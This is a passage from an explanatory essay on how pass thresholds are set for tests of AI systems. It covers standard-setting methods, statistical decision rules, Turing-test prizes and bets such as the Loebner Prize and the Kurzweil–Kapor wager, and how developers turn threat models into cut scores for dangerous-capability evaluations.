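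A panellist who held the five estimates given above would put the bookmark after the second question, since 0.8 is above 0.67 and 0.6 is below it. If the organisers had chosen 50% instead, the bookmark would come after the fourth question. In theory the choice should not matter much, because the organisers use the same percentage when they convert the bookmark into a level of ability. But this works only if panellists adjust their bookmarks to the percentage, and Lin says it is unclear how well they understand the percentage. If they ignore it, the organisers can raise or lower the cut score by choosing another percentage.

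Panellists also disagree about which questions are harder, and harder questions are not always more important. An easy question about a fatal drug interaction may matter more than a hard one about a rare enzyme.

Telling panellists the pass rate creates another problem. Lin quotes a later warning from Cizek that this kind of information pulls standards towards what people already achieve. On an AI test, panellists could learn from it that a particular company's new model was about to pass. Evaluators who fix thresholds beforehand are trying to keep this knowledge out of the decision.

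The contrasting-groups method uses real people instead of the imaginary candidate. One group ought to pass, such as experienced surgeons, and another ought to fail, such as beginners. Both groups take the test, and the organisers fit a bell curve to each group's scores and set the cut score where the curves cross.

Jørgensen, Konge and Subhi (2018), in *Contrasting groups' standard setting for consequences analysis in validity studies*, show that the contrasting groups method can give unstable results when the groups are small. In a study they describe, 11 trainees and 10 experienced doctors performed two simulated colonoscopies. In the first simulation, one trainee and all the experienced doctors passed. In the second, one trainee passed again, but seven of the ten experienced doctors failed. Either the second simulation measured something other than skill, or ten doctors were too few to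 set the cut score reliably.

### How much the choice of method matters

Different methods can give very different cut scores for the same test. In *Comparison of Standard Setting Procedures to Establish Defensible Passing Standards*, Tappan, Freeland and colleagues (2025) applied several methods to a practical exam in which physical therapy students help a patient move in bed. They calculated how many of 92 earlier students would have passed under each method.

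| Method | Cut score | Earlier students who would pass |
|---|---|---|
| Angoff | 67.8% | 98.9% |
| Patient safety | 85.0% on essential items and 66.1% on the rest | 96.7% |
| Contrasting groups | 83.3% | 71.7% |
| Borderline group (average score of students whom examiners rated as borderline) | 86.1% | 60.9% |

Experts who imagined a borderline student expected a score of about 68%, whereas the students whom examiners rated as borderline averaged 86%. Tappan and colleagues found that examiners' overall verdicts were much more closely related to how safely a student worked than to the total score, which likely explains part of the disagreement. A single cut score on the total cannot represent that standard, because good paperwork can make up for a dangerous mistake. The patient safety method avoids this by requiring a separate pass on the 14 items that every judge considered essential to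 safety.

Which method gives the higher cut score also varies. In *Comparison of standard-setting methods for the Korean Radiological Technologist Licensing Examination*, Park, Ahn and colleagues (2018) got a cut score of 71.3% from the Angoff method and 64.5% from the bookmark method. Shulruf, Coombes and colleagues (2018) say in *Cut-scores revisited* that there is no conclusive evidence about which method is most valid.

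In 1978 the educational researcher Gene Glass concluded that all cut scores were arbitrary or rested on arbitrary premises. He was right that no method discovers a true cut score, because how much competence is enough depends partly on what people value. But a panel that records its reasoning and disagreements gives critics something definite to dispute. The work takes a lot of time, however. Kim, Kang and Park (2022) report in *Possibility of independent use of the yes/no Angoff and Hofstee methods* that 14 panellists needed 800 minutes to set a cut score for one written exam.

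### Standard setting for AI tests

An Angoff panel for a dangerous-capability evaluation would have to picture a model that is only just dangerous. Unlike lecturers, who have taught many borderline students, the panellists would have no experience of such a model. Models also have uneven abilities, so one that could help an attacker might fail questions that every human expert finds easy. Asking the panel to picture a barely competent human expert would be more realistic, but the panel would then have to justify treating a model with the same score as equally capable.

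The contrasting-groups method has the same problem, since evaluators have few models they know to be dangerous. They could instead test human experts and novices and set the cut score between the two groups' scores. But a question can separate experts from novices because experts have spent years in a laboratory, while a model may answer it correctly because the answer was in its training data.

Recent AI research has borrowed pieces of standard setting. *EverydayBench* (2026), a benchmark of everyday digital work, counts a task as passed if the overall score is at least 85% and no part of the marking scheme scores below 3. This resembles the patient safety method, because a good total cannot make up for a serious failure in one part. The researchers recalculated the results of 1,463 runs with cut scores from 75% to 95%. The ranking of the 19 systems stayed much the same until 95%, where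 only 7% of runs passed. Other benchmark designers should copy this check, but a stable ranking does not show that 85% is the right level, which matters more than the ranking if a pass triggers safeguards.

*Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) places test items and language models on a single scale with the Rasch model, a formula that gives the chance of success from the difference between a solver's ability and an item's difficulty. The paper sets no pass mark, but a bookmark panel could use its scale to put items in order of difficulty. The scale is less reliable for models much weaker or stronger than those used to build it, and a new frontier model may well be stronger.

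*STREAM (ChemBio)* includes sample wording for a cut score that a developer has preregistered with someone else. In this invented example, science undergraduates score 60% on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. A score below 60% is strong evidence that a model lacks expert-level ability, while a score of 60% or more is only minor evidence that it has the ability and leads to further testing. The difference makes sense because the test is multiple-choice and probably much easier than helping someone in a real laboratory.

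The sample wording does not specify the number of test questions. With 100 questions, a model that would get 62% right in the long run has about a 30% chance of scoring below 60%. Bad luck would then lead the developer to report strong evidence against a capability.

### From a score to a verdict

A decision rule has to allow for this kind of luck. In the 2014 contest described earlier, Eugene Goostman convinced 10 of 30 interrogators, and the organisers required more than 30%. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that, over many experiments, captures the true value about 95% of the time. For 10 out of 30, the interval runs from about 19% to 51%. A program with a true rate of exactly 30% would convince 10 or more interrogators about 41% of the time.

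The same result can therefore pass or fail under the same cut score.

| Decision rule, with a cut score of 30% | Verdict on 10 out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Pass if the measured rate is above 30% | Pass |
| Pass only if the whole interval is above 30% | Fail |
| Pass unless the whole interval is below 30% | Pass |

Under the second rule, Goostman would have had to convince 14 of the 30 interrogators. If it had gone on convincing one in three, it would have needed about 730 interrogators to pass. A committee awarding a prize would sensibly use this rule, because it puts the burden of proof on the machine. An evaluator worried about a dangerous capability has reason to prefer the third rule, under which the model counts as capable until the evidence shows otherwise.

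A model that fails every attempt at a task may still have a success rate above zero. Suppose a model fails all ten attempts. If its true success rate were 26%, it would have a 0.74 chance of failing each time, and 0.74 multiplied by itself ten times is about 0.05. Ten failures therefore rule out success rates above 26% with 95% confidence, but they don't rule out lower rates.

| Attempts, all failures | Highest success rate still plausible |
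|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

If a model fails every one of a large number of attempts, the 95% upper confidence limit on its success rate is roughly three divided by the number of attempts. This partly answers Gekker and colleagues' question of how many failures are enough to rule out an ability. If a 1% success rate would be dangerous, the model must fail 299 times in a row to rule it out with 95% confidence. At a 1% success rate, an attacker who can try 100 times would succeed at least once about 63% of the time. Better prompts or tools could still raise the model's success rate.

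### Showing that a machine does as well as a human

In Jones and Bergen's three-party games, a machine passed if its win rate was not significantly below 50%. A significance test like this limits the risk of declaring a difference when there is none, but it can easily miss a real difference, especially in a small study. At the usual 5% significance level, a machine with a true win rate of 40% would pass about 87% of the time in a study of 20 games, but only about 1% of the time in a study of 400. The rule is flawed because an experimenter who wants the machine to pass can improve its chances by running fewer games.

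Jones and Bergen (2025) acknowledge in their preprint, *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, that their criterion "requires confirming a null result". Their check with the chatbot ELIZA shows that the games could detect a large difference, but does not show whether they could detect a difference of five or ten points.

Equivalence testing reverses the burden of proof. Before the experiment, researchers choose a margin, which is the largest difference they are willing to ignore. With a margin of 10 points, a machine counts as equivalent to a human if its whole confidence interval lies between 40% and 60%. A small study makes passing harder because it produces a wide interval.

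Meta's LLaMa, playing with a persona, won 49 of its 108 games against undergraduates, or 45%, with an interval from about 36% to 55%. It passed under Jones and Bergen's rule but does not meet the 10-point margin, because its true win rate could plausibly be as low as 36%. It has not failed either, since 50% is also inside the interval, so 108 games were too few to decide. A machine that truly wins half its games needs about 260 games to have an 80% chance of meeting this margin.

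The plan should also cover what happens after an inconclusive result. Researchers who keep adding games until they get the answer they want will get it too often. If they test for a significant difference at five evenly spaced points and stop as soon as they find one, the risk of a false finding rises from 5% to about 14%.

GPT-4.5 with its persona scored 73%, which is above the upper limit of 60%, so it fails an equivalence test. It passes a non-inferiority test, which uses only the lower limit of 40%. Turing's criterion fits the non-inferiority test, but a company that wants its chatbot to behave like an ordinary customer might need both limits.

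There is no formula for choosing the margin. Ten points would be generous for a contest between two chess players but may be reasonable for a casual chat. Like a cut score, the margin needs a justification that people can examine before they know the result.

In their exam study, Kassab and colleagues also had five language models act as Angoff judges. The models' average cut score was 68.9%, against 69.1% for the lecturers. The difference was not significant, which alone would be weak evidence of agreement, but its 95% interval ran from about −2 to +3 points, so the two panels agreed to within about three points on this exam. Kassab and colleagues do not claim that models are equivalent to expert judges. They studied one exam at one school, and they note that the models may agree with each other because they learned from similar data.

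### When observations are not independent

All these intervals assume that each game or question provides independent evidence, which is often untrue. If one gullible interrogator judges ten games, all ten results are biased in the machine's favour. Similarly, a machine that correctly answers one question about a passage or computer network is more likely to answer the others about it correctly. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends calculating margins of error from groups of related questions instead of treating every question as independent.

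Suppose a model gets half the questions right on a 100-question test made up of 20 groups of five, and results within a group have a correlation of 0.5. The 100 questions then carry as much information as about 33 independent ones. The 95% interval widens from about 10 points on either side of the score to about 17.

Whether it matters that judges take part in more than one game depends on the design. Each of Jones and Bergen's interrogators judged four games but met LLaMa with the persona only once, so no gullible interrogator could count twice towards its score of 45%. But the human witnesses also took part in several games, and an unusually dull or lively witness could have affected more than one result.

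### Weighing the two errors

Evaluators must still decide how sure they need to be before they act. Jørgensen and colleagues note that organisers can move a cut score away from the point where the two curves cross if one kind of error worries them more. Decision theory gives a rule for how far to move it.

Suppose a developer must decide whether to add safeguards to a model that has probability *p* of being dangerous. Adding safeguards to a harmless model is a false alarm, with loss *F*. Leaving a dangerous model without them is a miss, with loss *M*.

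1. If the developer adds safeguards, the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *F*.
2. If the developer does not, the expected cost is *p* × *M*.
3. Adding safeguards is therefore better when *p* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *F*, which is the same as *p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should act when the probability that the model is dangerous exceeds 1/21, or about 5%, even if the model is probably harmless. For a prize, a false alarm may be the worse error. If wrongly paying out is four times as bad as wrongly withholding the money, the committee should pay only when it is more than 80% sure that the machine has the ability.

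The rule treats safeguards as fully effective. If they would prevent only half the harm, the threshold rises from about 5% to about 9%.

To use the rule with a test, the developer must convert the probability into a score. Suppose a model becomes dangerous when its true success rate on some set of tasks reaches 60%, which is the capability threshold. The measured score may differ from the true rate because of luck or poor prompting. If this error follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 6 points, and the developer had no strong expectation before the test, a model that scores 60% has a 50% chance of being over the threshold, and one that scores 50% has about a 5% chance. If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should therefore act at 50%, which becomes the warning threshold.

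| Cost of a miss, compared with a false alarm | Act when the probability of danger exceeds | Warning threshold if the error is 3 points | If it is 6 points | If it is 12 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 50% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 5 times | 17% | 57% | 54% | 48% |
| 20 times | 5% | 55% | 50% | 40% |
| 100 times | 1% | 53% | 46% | 32% |

The warning threshold falls further below the capability threshold as misses become more harmful or the test becomes less precise. A developer who finds a warning threshold of 40% too restrictive can raise it to 50% by halving the measurement error, without taking more risk. This gives developers a reason to pay for larger tests and better elicitation.

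Nobody knows with any accuracy how much harm a miss would do, and the people harmed would mostly not be those who pay for the safeguards. But a developer who refuses to estimate the harm still implicitly decides how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. A developer who waits until a model is more likely than not to be dangerous is treating a miss as no worse than a false alarm, and one who waits for 95% certainty is treating a false alarm as 19 times as bad as a miss, which would be hard to defend in public.

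Less burdensome responses make sense at lower probabilities, so a developer can set one warning threshold for extra testing and a higher one for more burdensome safeguards. Gekker and colleagues recommend measuring ability within some margin of the critical level as well as at it, so that evaluators can follow a model's progress. The margin should also allow time to build the safeguards. If scores rise by 5 points a month and safeguards take two months to build, the developer has to start work at a score 10 points lower than it otherwise would.

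## Prizes, bets and contracts with the pass condition written beforehand

Prizes, bets and contracts determine who gets paid, so the people who write them have a practical reason to state the pass threshold in full. Seven cases dating back to 1991 show that few of them manage to.

### The Loebner Prize

In 1990 Hugh Loebner, a manufacturer of theatre equipment, pledged $100,000 and a gold medal for the first computer whose responses were indistinguishable from a human's. According to the prize's home page, *The Loebner Prize in Artificial Intelligence*, a smaller sum and a bronze medal went each year to the most human-like entry, regardless of how good it was in absolute terms.

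The first contest took place in Boston on 8 November 1991. Shieber, one of the referees, describes it in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (1994). The prize committee knew that no program could pass Turing's game, so it limited each conversation to one topic and told the judges not to use "trickery or guile". Ten judges questioned six programs and two humans. They had about seven minutes with each, cut from fifteen to meet press deadlines. Each judge ranked all eight from least to most human and marked where they thought the computers ended and the people began.

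On average, the judges ranked both humans above every program, but five of the ten classified the winning program as human. Its author, Joseph Weintraub, had chosen "whimsical conversation" as his topic, so when the program replied with nonsense it seemed to be joking. When Shieber asked him how he would have exposed it, Weintraub first suggested typing gibberish to see whether the program repeated it later, then suggested asking the same question several times. Both methods broke the rule against trickery. Three judges mistook a woman discussing Shakespeare for a computer, at least one of them because she knew too much.

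Weintraub advertised his program as the "first to pass the Turing Test". The philosopher Daniel Dennett, who headed the committee, threatened to sue, and Weintraub apparently dropped the claim. The committee had a clear rule for choosing the annual winner, but it collected the judges' human-or-computer verdicts only for information. It had not said what share of judges a program must fool to pass, so Weintraub could set his own threshold.

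The restrictions on conversation were also vague. The referees debated which questions about Washington, DC, a judge could fairly ask. "Are there many marmosets in Washington?" seemed like a trick, but the same question about the Washington zoo seemed acceptable.

Shieber mainly criticized the prize for coming too early. He argued that a technology prize works when its purpose is clear and the task is just beyond what engineers can do. The Kremer prize for human-powered flight, set up in 1959, met both conditions, and a team won it in 1977. He contrasted it with an imaginary prize founded in 1492 and awarded every year for the highest human-powered flight. The first winner puts springs on his shoes, and later contestants build bigger springs, because nobody can invent the wing in a year.

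Loebner replied in *Why a Loebner Prize* that an annual award gave contestants time for long-term work because they could count on another contest the next year. The early results favour Shieber's position. In 1992 the number of programs fell from six to three, and Shieber reports that Weintraub won again with the same strategy.

The committee later resigned. Loebner then made the gold medal harder to win by requiring the program to handle sound and images, which provoked a "fire storm of protest", as Loebner (2001) told Harnad in an email. Years later, the organisers had still not defined this requirement. A program that passed in text alone could win a silver medal and $25,000.

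The rules for the silver medal were much more precise. Under *Loebner Prize 2006*, the contest announcement Loebner posted in 2005, four judges would compare each finalist with a different human for 27 minutes. A program would win the silver if at least two judges found it more human than the person. This rule was fairly lenient. If the comparisons were independent, a program that beat the human a quarter of the time would have a 26% chance of winning the silver, and with four such finalists, the chance of at least one winning would be about 70%.

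Reporters sometimes used a different pass mark from the one set for the prize. In 2008 a program called Elbot convinced a quarter of the judges, which TechNewsWorld described as very close to the 30% needed to pass the Turing test. The same report said that the silver medal required convincing half the judges, so Elbot missed it by a wide margin. In 2011 neither mark was met, because every judge picked out the computer every time, according to the University of Exeter's *Loebner Prize* (2011).

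Loebner died in 2016, and his funding ended. In *Loebner Prize 2019 (unofficial announcement from organiser)* (2019), the organiser called the traditional contest "unsustainable" and said there would be no money or medals for anyone who wanted to stage it. The last event was held that September as part of a public exhibition at Swansea University. The BBC's *The hobbyists competing to make AI human* reported beforehand that the public would judge and that no humans would compete against the programs. No program ever won the silver or gold medal, though programs that might have done so appeared a few years after the contest ended.

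### The Kurzweil–Kapor bet

In 2002 the inventor Ray Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test by the end of 2029. The $20,000 stake goes to a charity of the winner's choice. *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) sets out the rules, which took the two men months to negotiate.

In each trial, three judges interview one computer and three human "foils", spending two hours with each. A trial therefore takes 24 hours of interviews. The computer has to meet two conditions:

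1. At least two of the three judges say that it is human.
2. The judges rank the four participants from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human), and the computer's median rank is at least as high as that of two of the three foils.

Trusting judges could pass any machine on the first condition alone, as they could in a two-party game. The second condition compares the computer with people in the same test. Kapor (2002) wanted a similar comparison, writing in *Why I Think I Will Win* that a computer must communicate at least as competently as a person.

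The rules call for at least three trials but do not say how many the computer must pass. The number matters because even a computer that the judges could not tell from a human would meet both conditions in about 56% of trials. This figure assumes that each judge ranks the participants in random order and calls the lowest one the machine.

| Trials the computer must pass, out of three | Chance that a perfectly human-like computer wins the bet |
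|---|---|
| One | 92% |
| Two | 59% |
| Three | 18% |

A committee will have to settle this and other details. Kurzweil and Kapor each appoint one member, and those two choose a third. This is a sensible way to handle gaps, but the committee would do better to fix the number before it sees a trial.

The definition of a human may also cause trouble, because it excludes anyone whose intelligence has been enhanced by a machine, including an external computer. A strict reading could rule out nearly everyone who might serve as a judge or foil in 2029.

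Kurzweil declined to claim victory when people congratulated him after the Eugene Goostman announcement. In *My view on the chatbot claiming to pass the Turing test*, Kurzweil (2014) said it was premature to claim that the chatbot had passed. He objected that the conversations lasted only five minutes and that posing as a 13-year-old with limited English effectively restricted the test. The rules of his own bet support the first objection but not the second, since they let every participant invent a life history. A computer could also pose as a 13-year-old in 2029, but it would have to keep up the act for two hours with each judge.

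The bet between Kurzweil and Kapor is still open. Jones and Bergen's games lasted at most 15 minutes and the Finnish ones at most 100 minutes, so neither experiment meets the bet's two-hour requirement. On the forecasting website Metaculus, the 524 people who answered *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test in the Kurzweil/Kapor Longbet?* (2020) collectively gave Kurzweil an 85% chance of winning.

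### The Winograd Schema Challenge

Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern wanted a test that a machine could not pass by joking or changing the subject. In *The Winograd Schema Challenge* (2012), they proposed questions about what a pronoun refers to. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", the machine has to say whether "it" means the trophy or the suitcase. Replacing "big" with "small" changes the answer. People find this easy because they know how objects fit into containers.

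The format needs no judge, since each question has one right answer. The software company Nuance offered $25,000 to a program that matched human performance, and the organisers set the pass mark at 90%. At the only contest, in New York in July 2016, the best entry got 58% right in the first round, where guessing would have scored about 45%. No entry reached the second round or won the prize, and nobody disputed the result.

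By 2019, language models with extra training on similar questions were scoring above 90% on the published set of Winograd schemas. The contest was no longer running, so no one collected the money. Levesque and his colleagues had expected a machine that could answer such questions to be thinking in the full sense we apply to people. But in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2023), Kocijan, Davis, Morgenstern and colleagues accepted that machines had beaten the test and denied that this meant they had acquired common sense.

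Two of the people who proposed the test thus rejected, with some reason, the conclusion they had once hoped to draw from it. The original paper asked for questions that nobody could answer from simple statistics about which words occur together, but such questions are hard to write. For *WinoGrande*, Sakaguchi and colleagues (2019) collected a much larger set and filtered out questions that gave such clues. A model that scored 90% on the original questions scored 79% on the new ones, where people scored 94%.

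The cut score was clear and answers were marked against a key, but there was no good reason to believe that scoring 90% on these questions required common sense. Estimating beforehand how well a system without common sense might do could have tested that assumption, though in 2012 hardly anyone could have guessed how much a program would learn from text.

### Caplan's economics exams

In January 2023 the economist Bryan Caplan gave ChatGPT a midterm exam from his labour economics course, and it earned a D. He then bet Matthew Barnett, an AI forecaster, that no AI would get As on five of six of his exams before the end of January 2029.

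Two months later, GPT-4 scored 73 out of 100 on the same exam, an A on Caplan's scale, as he described in *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A* (2023). Some readers suspected the model had learned the answers from his earlier post about the exam. Caplan gave it a newer exam, and it got another A.

Two As fell short of the five the bet required, but Caplan accepted both grades, even though they suggested he was going to lose. The bet has an obvious flaw in its design, because Caplan grades the exams himself and knows which answers came from a machine. But this made the good grades more convincing, since he had a reason to mark GPT-4 down. A low grade from him would have been much less persuasive, and Barnett would have had good grounds to ask for another examiner.

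Caplan also had a grading scale that he had used on students for years, so he did not have to invent a standard for machines. ChatGPT's D and GPT-4's first A were both his grades for the same exam. The bet did not specify how to handle an exam that a model might have seen in training, but a new exam easily solved that problem.

### Alexander's image bet

In June 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander bet a commenter named Vitor $100 that AI would master "image compositionality" within three years. Image generators could draw an astronaut, a fox and lipstick, but they tended to put the lipstick on the astronaut when the prompt asked for it on the fox. Vitor thought solving this would require a real understanding of the world.

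*Now I Really Won That AI Bet* (Alexander, 2025) reprints the terms of a bet on AI image generation. On 1 June 2025, the best available model would produce ten images for each of five prompts, such as "Pixel art of a farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball". Alexander would win if, for at least three prompts, one of the ten images was correct "in every particular". If he and his opponent disagreed, the writer Gwern would decide. They later agreed to let robots stand in for people, because some models would not generate images of humans.

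After three months, Alexander announced that he had won. Readers objected, and Edwin Chen, whose company Surge evaluates AI systems, had his staff grade the images. They judged that the images satisfied one prompt out of five. They found that the bell on a llama's tail looked more like a globe and that the basketball was more orange than red. Alexander withdrew his claim and waited.

| Date | Model | Who scored the images | Prompts correct |
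|---|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | Google Imagen | Alexander | 3 |
| September 2022 | Google Imagen | Surge | 1 |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | Surge | 2 |
| December 2024 | Google Imagen 3 | Alexander | 3 |
| June 2025 | ChatGPT 4o | Alexander, with Gwern's agreement | 5 |

The January 2024 score caused another argument, because forecasters had put a 62% chance on Chen granting the win for 2023, and some were furious when he didn't. Scores for Imagen 3 also varied. The LessWrong post *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3* gave that model four out of five, using only four images per prompt.

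All these disputes were about what "correct in every particular" allows. The terms never defined the phrase, and Gwern still had to use some discretion in 2025, when he accepted a ball as red because the whole picture had a yellow tint. By then his discretion hardly mattered, because the model had five prompts correct and would still have passed if it had lost two on technicalities.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus conceded that Alexander had won the bet, but in *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap* he disputed the suggestion that AI had therefore mastered compositionality. The rules support his distinction because they allowed ten attempts at each prompt, so a model that got each image right only 7% of the time would have had slightly better than even odds of winning. ChatGPT 4o got all five prompts right on the first try, but Alexander found that it failed on a longer prompt about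 a fox with a newspaper, a basketball and a raven.

### Metaculus and "weakly general AI"

Metaculus tried to avoid depending on any one test. Its question about the first "weakly general" AI, which opened in 2020, requires a single system to do four things:

1. Reliably pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner silver medal.
2. Score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge.
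3. Reach the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, a US college admissions test, working from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data.
4. Learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen alone and explore all 24 rooms of it, with less than 100 hours of play.

The system also has to be unified, so that it can, for example, explain its answers to the SAT questions. This stops anyone from passing by bundling four separate programs together.

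Combining tests makes a false pass less likely, since a trick that works on one is unlikely to work on the others, but it also makes a false fail more likely. If a capable system had an independent 80% chance of meeting each condition, it would meet all four only 41% of the time. Someone must also run all four tests on the same system, and a company that sells a model for office work has little reason to train it to play a video game from 1984.

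The question is still open, but some of its conditions are now hard to apply. No Loebner contest has taken place since 2019, and the rules for its silver medal varied, so whoever resolves the question must decide which version to use. The limit of ten SAT exams made sense for a system trained specifically for the exam. A language model trained on a large part of the web has probably seen many more, and its developer may be unable to count them. A strict reading of this condition excludes most of today's leading models, however good they are at mathematics.

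### The AGI clause

The contract between Microsoft and OpenAI involved far more money than any prize or bet. Some of Microsoft's rights were to end when OpenAI reached AGI, which OpenAI's charter defines only in general terms. In December 2024 the news site The Information reported that the companies had also agreed on a financial definition, under which OpenAI would have AGI once it had systems that could generate at least $100 billion in profits.

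Profit is easier to check than intelligence, but it depends on prices, competition and the cost of computing as well as on what a system can do. A company could make $100 billion from a system that is good at one lucrative task, or lose money on one that can do every job. The word "able" is also open to dispute, because OpenAI could claim that its systems were capable of earning the money before they had earned it.

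The October 2025 agreement let an expert panel decide whether OpenAI had reached AGI, and it reduced the consequences of that decision. Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, even if they were AGI, while OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel confirmed AGI.

In April 2026 the companies amended the contract again, announcing that the revenue payments would run until 2030, up to a fixed total, regardless of OpenAI's technological progress. This replaced a threshold that nobody knew how to apply with a date and a payment cap. For two companies that needed to plan, this was probably wiser than trying to write another definition, but it works only because they could agree on payments without knowing what the technology could do. Someone who needs to know whether a model is dangerous can't use a date instead of a test.

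### Which verdicts people accepted

| Case | Who decides | What the threshold left open | Outcome | Reaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loebner Prize | Panels of judges | In 1991, the share of judges to fool; later, the test for the gold medal | No silver or gold medal | Failures accepted; the 1991 winner's claim to have passed rejected |
| Kurzweil–Kapor | Three judges, under rules from a committee | How many trials the computer must pass | Open until the end of 2029 | Kurzweil declined to claim a win in 2014 |
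| Winograd Schema Challenge | Answer key | Whether 90% requires common sense | Failed in 2016; models passed the 90% line by 2019 | Scores accepted, their meaning disputed |
| Caplan–Barnett | Caplan | What to do about exams seen in training | Two As in 2023 | Caplan accepted the grades |
| Alexander–Vitor | The parties, then Gwern | What counts as "correct in every particular" | Claimed in 2022, won in 2025 | Early claim rejected, final result accepted, its meaning disputed |
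| Metaculus question | Metaculus | Which silver-medal rules apply; how to count exams in training data | Open | No verdict yet |
| Microsoft–OpenAI | OpenAI, then an expert panel | Tasks, comparison group and cut score | No declaration before the 2026 amendment | The companies changed the contract |

People more readily accepted a pass declared by someone with no stake in it, or with a stake in the opposite result, such as Gwern or Caplan. Weintraub in 1991 and Alexander in 2022 judged their own success, and others rejected both claims. Clear margins also helped. Nobody disputed a score of 58% against a threshold of 90%, or five successful prompts when three were enough, but Alexander's early claim depended on the colour of a basketball.

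Precise scoring did not prevent disagreement about what a pass meant. The Winograd challenge had the clearest scoring of the seven, and Alexander's final result satisfied the agreed judge. Critics accepted both results but rejected the larger conclusions, about common sense in the first case and compositionality in the second. Caplan and Barnett avoided most of this disagreement because they bet on grades on economics exams and claimed little beyond that.

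Thresholds became harder to apply over time. The Metaculus question relies on a contest that no longer exists, and the Kurzweil–Kapor rules define a human by the standards of 2001. It is therefore useful for a long bet to include a procedure for changing its rules, as Kurzweil and Kapor's did, provided that the people who can change them are not all on one side.

Seven cases are too few to show that any of these features caused the reactions, and only four have produced a result that people could accept or reject. The cases are also well known rather than randomly sampled. Disputes attract attention, so bets that were paid without argument are probably missing, and disputes may be less common than this list suggests.

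## How developers set thresholds for dangerous capabilities

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could help cause severe harm. Its developer hopes the model will fail, whereas in a prize contest or a bet somebody wants the machine to pass. A pass can oblige the company to pay for better security, restrict its customers or delay a release. Most models will fail a hard test if nobody gives them good tools and instructions, so a fail is easy to get.

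At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks "would be deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated. They also agreed that it should be possible to assess whether a threshold has been breached (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*). Companies publish their thresholds in safety frameworks, which list the capabilities that would require stronger safeguards.

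### From a feared harm to a number

Gekker and colleagues describe how evaluators can get from a general fear to a threshold. Evaluators start with the decision that depends on the evaluation, then write a threat model, which describes who might use an AI system to do harm and how. Each later step narrows down what to test.

The official in the earlier infrastructure example is responsible for one jurisdiction and is thinking about the next year. If the jurisdiction has no nuclear plants, the evaluators can ignore attacks on them. The attackers in this threat model are software developers who work at their targets, so they already know how to program and are familiar with the workplace. A model that assists with ordinary programming or finds public information about the target helps them little. They don't know how to move between computers inside a protected network while still running malicious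 code, so this is the critical capability to test.

| Step | Question | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Who could do what harm? | Software developers attack the infrastructure they work for |
| Critical capability | What stops them now? | They cannot spread malicious code through a protected network |
| Comparison group | Who would be using the model? | Developers without security expertise |
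| Test task | What must the model do? | Write code that spreads through a network and does damage, such as wiping a server |
| Cut score | How often must it succeed? | 10% of the time |
| Consequence | What follows from the result? | Experts decide whether to allow deployment |

Suppose an attack has five steps, and an attacker has a 90% chance of completing each of the first four but only a 5% chance of completing the last. The whole attack succeeds about 3% of the time. A model that made the four easy steps certain would raise this to 5%, while a model that brought the hard step up to 90% would raise it to 59%. An evaluation that tests mostly easy steps could give the first model the higher score.

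The threat model also affects the scoring. A model that gets each of five steps right 80% of the time will complete all five in about 33% of attempts. That figure is the relevant one if developers fear a model acting alone. If they fear a person working with the model, the success rate may be closer to 80%, because the person can repair a failed step. With a cut score of 50%, the model would then pass only under the second threat model.

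Gekker and colleagues require that a threshold be measurable, that it correspond to the harm, and that experts be able to agree on whether a model has crossed it. The 10% line does well on the first and third requirements but is weaker on the second, because nothing in the example explains why 10% is dangerous and 5% is not. An insider who can try repeatedly without being noticed needs a much lower success rate than one who will be arrested after the first attempt. Experts can argue about this while they design the test, when no release depends on the answer.

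### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

One way to justify a number like 10% is to start from how much risk people are willing to accept. A risk threshold specifies how likely and how severe a harm may be. *Responsible Scaling*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, gives the example of a 0.01 percentage-point chance of a biological catastrophe that would have been impossible without AI. A capability threshold specifies what a model must be able to do, which is easier to test than the risk of harm.

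Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung compared risk thresholds with capability thresholds in 2024. They want developers to decide on an acceptable level of risk, use it to help set capability thresholds, and then make most decisions by the capability thresholds. Their position supports both Raman and colleagues, who cite them in favour of risk thresholds, and Gekker and colleagues, who cite them in favour of relying mainly on capability thresholds.

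A short calculation can convert risk to capability. Suppose *N* people a year attempt a catastrophic attack, each with a very small chance *p* of succeeding without AI. If a model multiplies that chance by *u*, the uplift, it adds about *N* × *p* × (*u* − 1) to the yearly probability of a catastrophe. The table uses invented figures to show how much uplift would add 0.01 percentage points to that probability.

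| People who try each year | Chance that each succeeds without AI | Uplift that adds 0.01 percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 10 million | 2 times |
| 100 | 1 in 10 million | 11 times |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1 million | 1.1 times |

Nobody knows the real figures to within a factor of ten, so a single risk threshold is compatible with very different capability thresholds. Raman and colleagues make the same complaint about risk estimates for rare catastrophes, which tend to give a wide range when a developer needs a single cutoff. The calculation is still worth doing because it shows which guess matters, and an expert who disagrees with the developer's estimate of the number of attackers can say so and recalculate.

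Raman and colleagues also object that company frameworks focus on catastrophes, such as attacks with biological weapons, and leave out harms that build up slowly, such as discrimination or the spread of misinformation. They have a point about which harms get attention. But slow harms depend heavily on how many people use a system and for what, and developers can learn little about either by testing the model before release.

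### Measuring uplift

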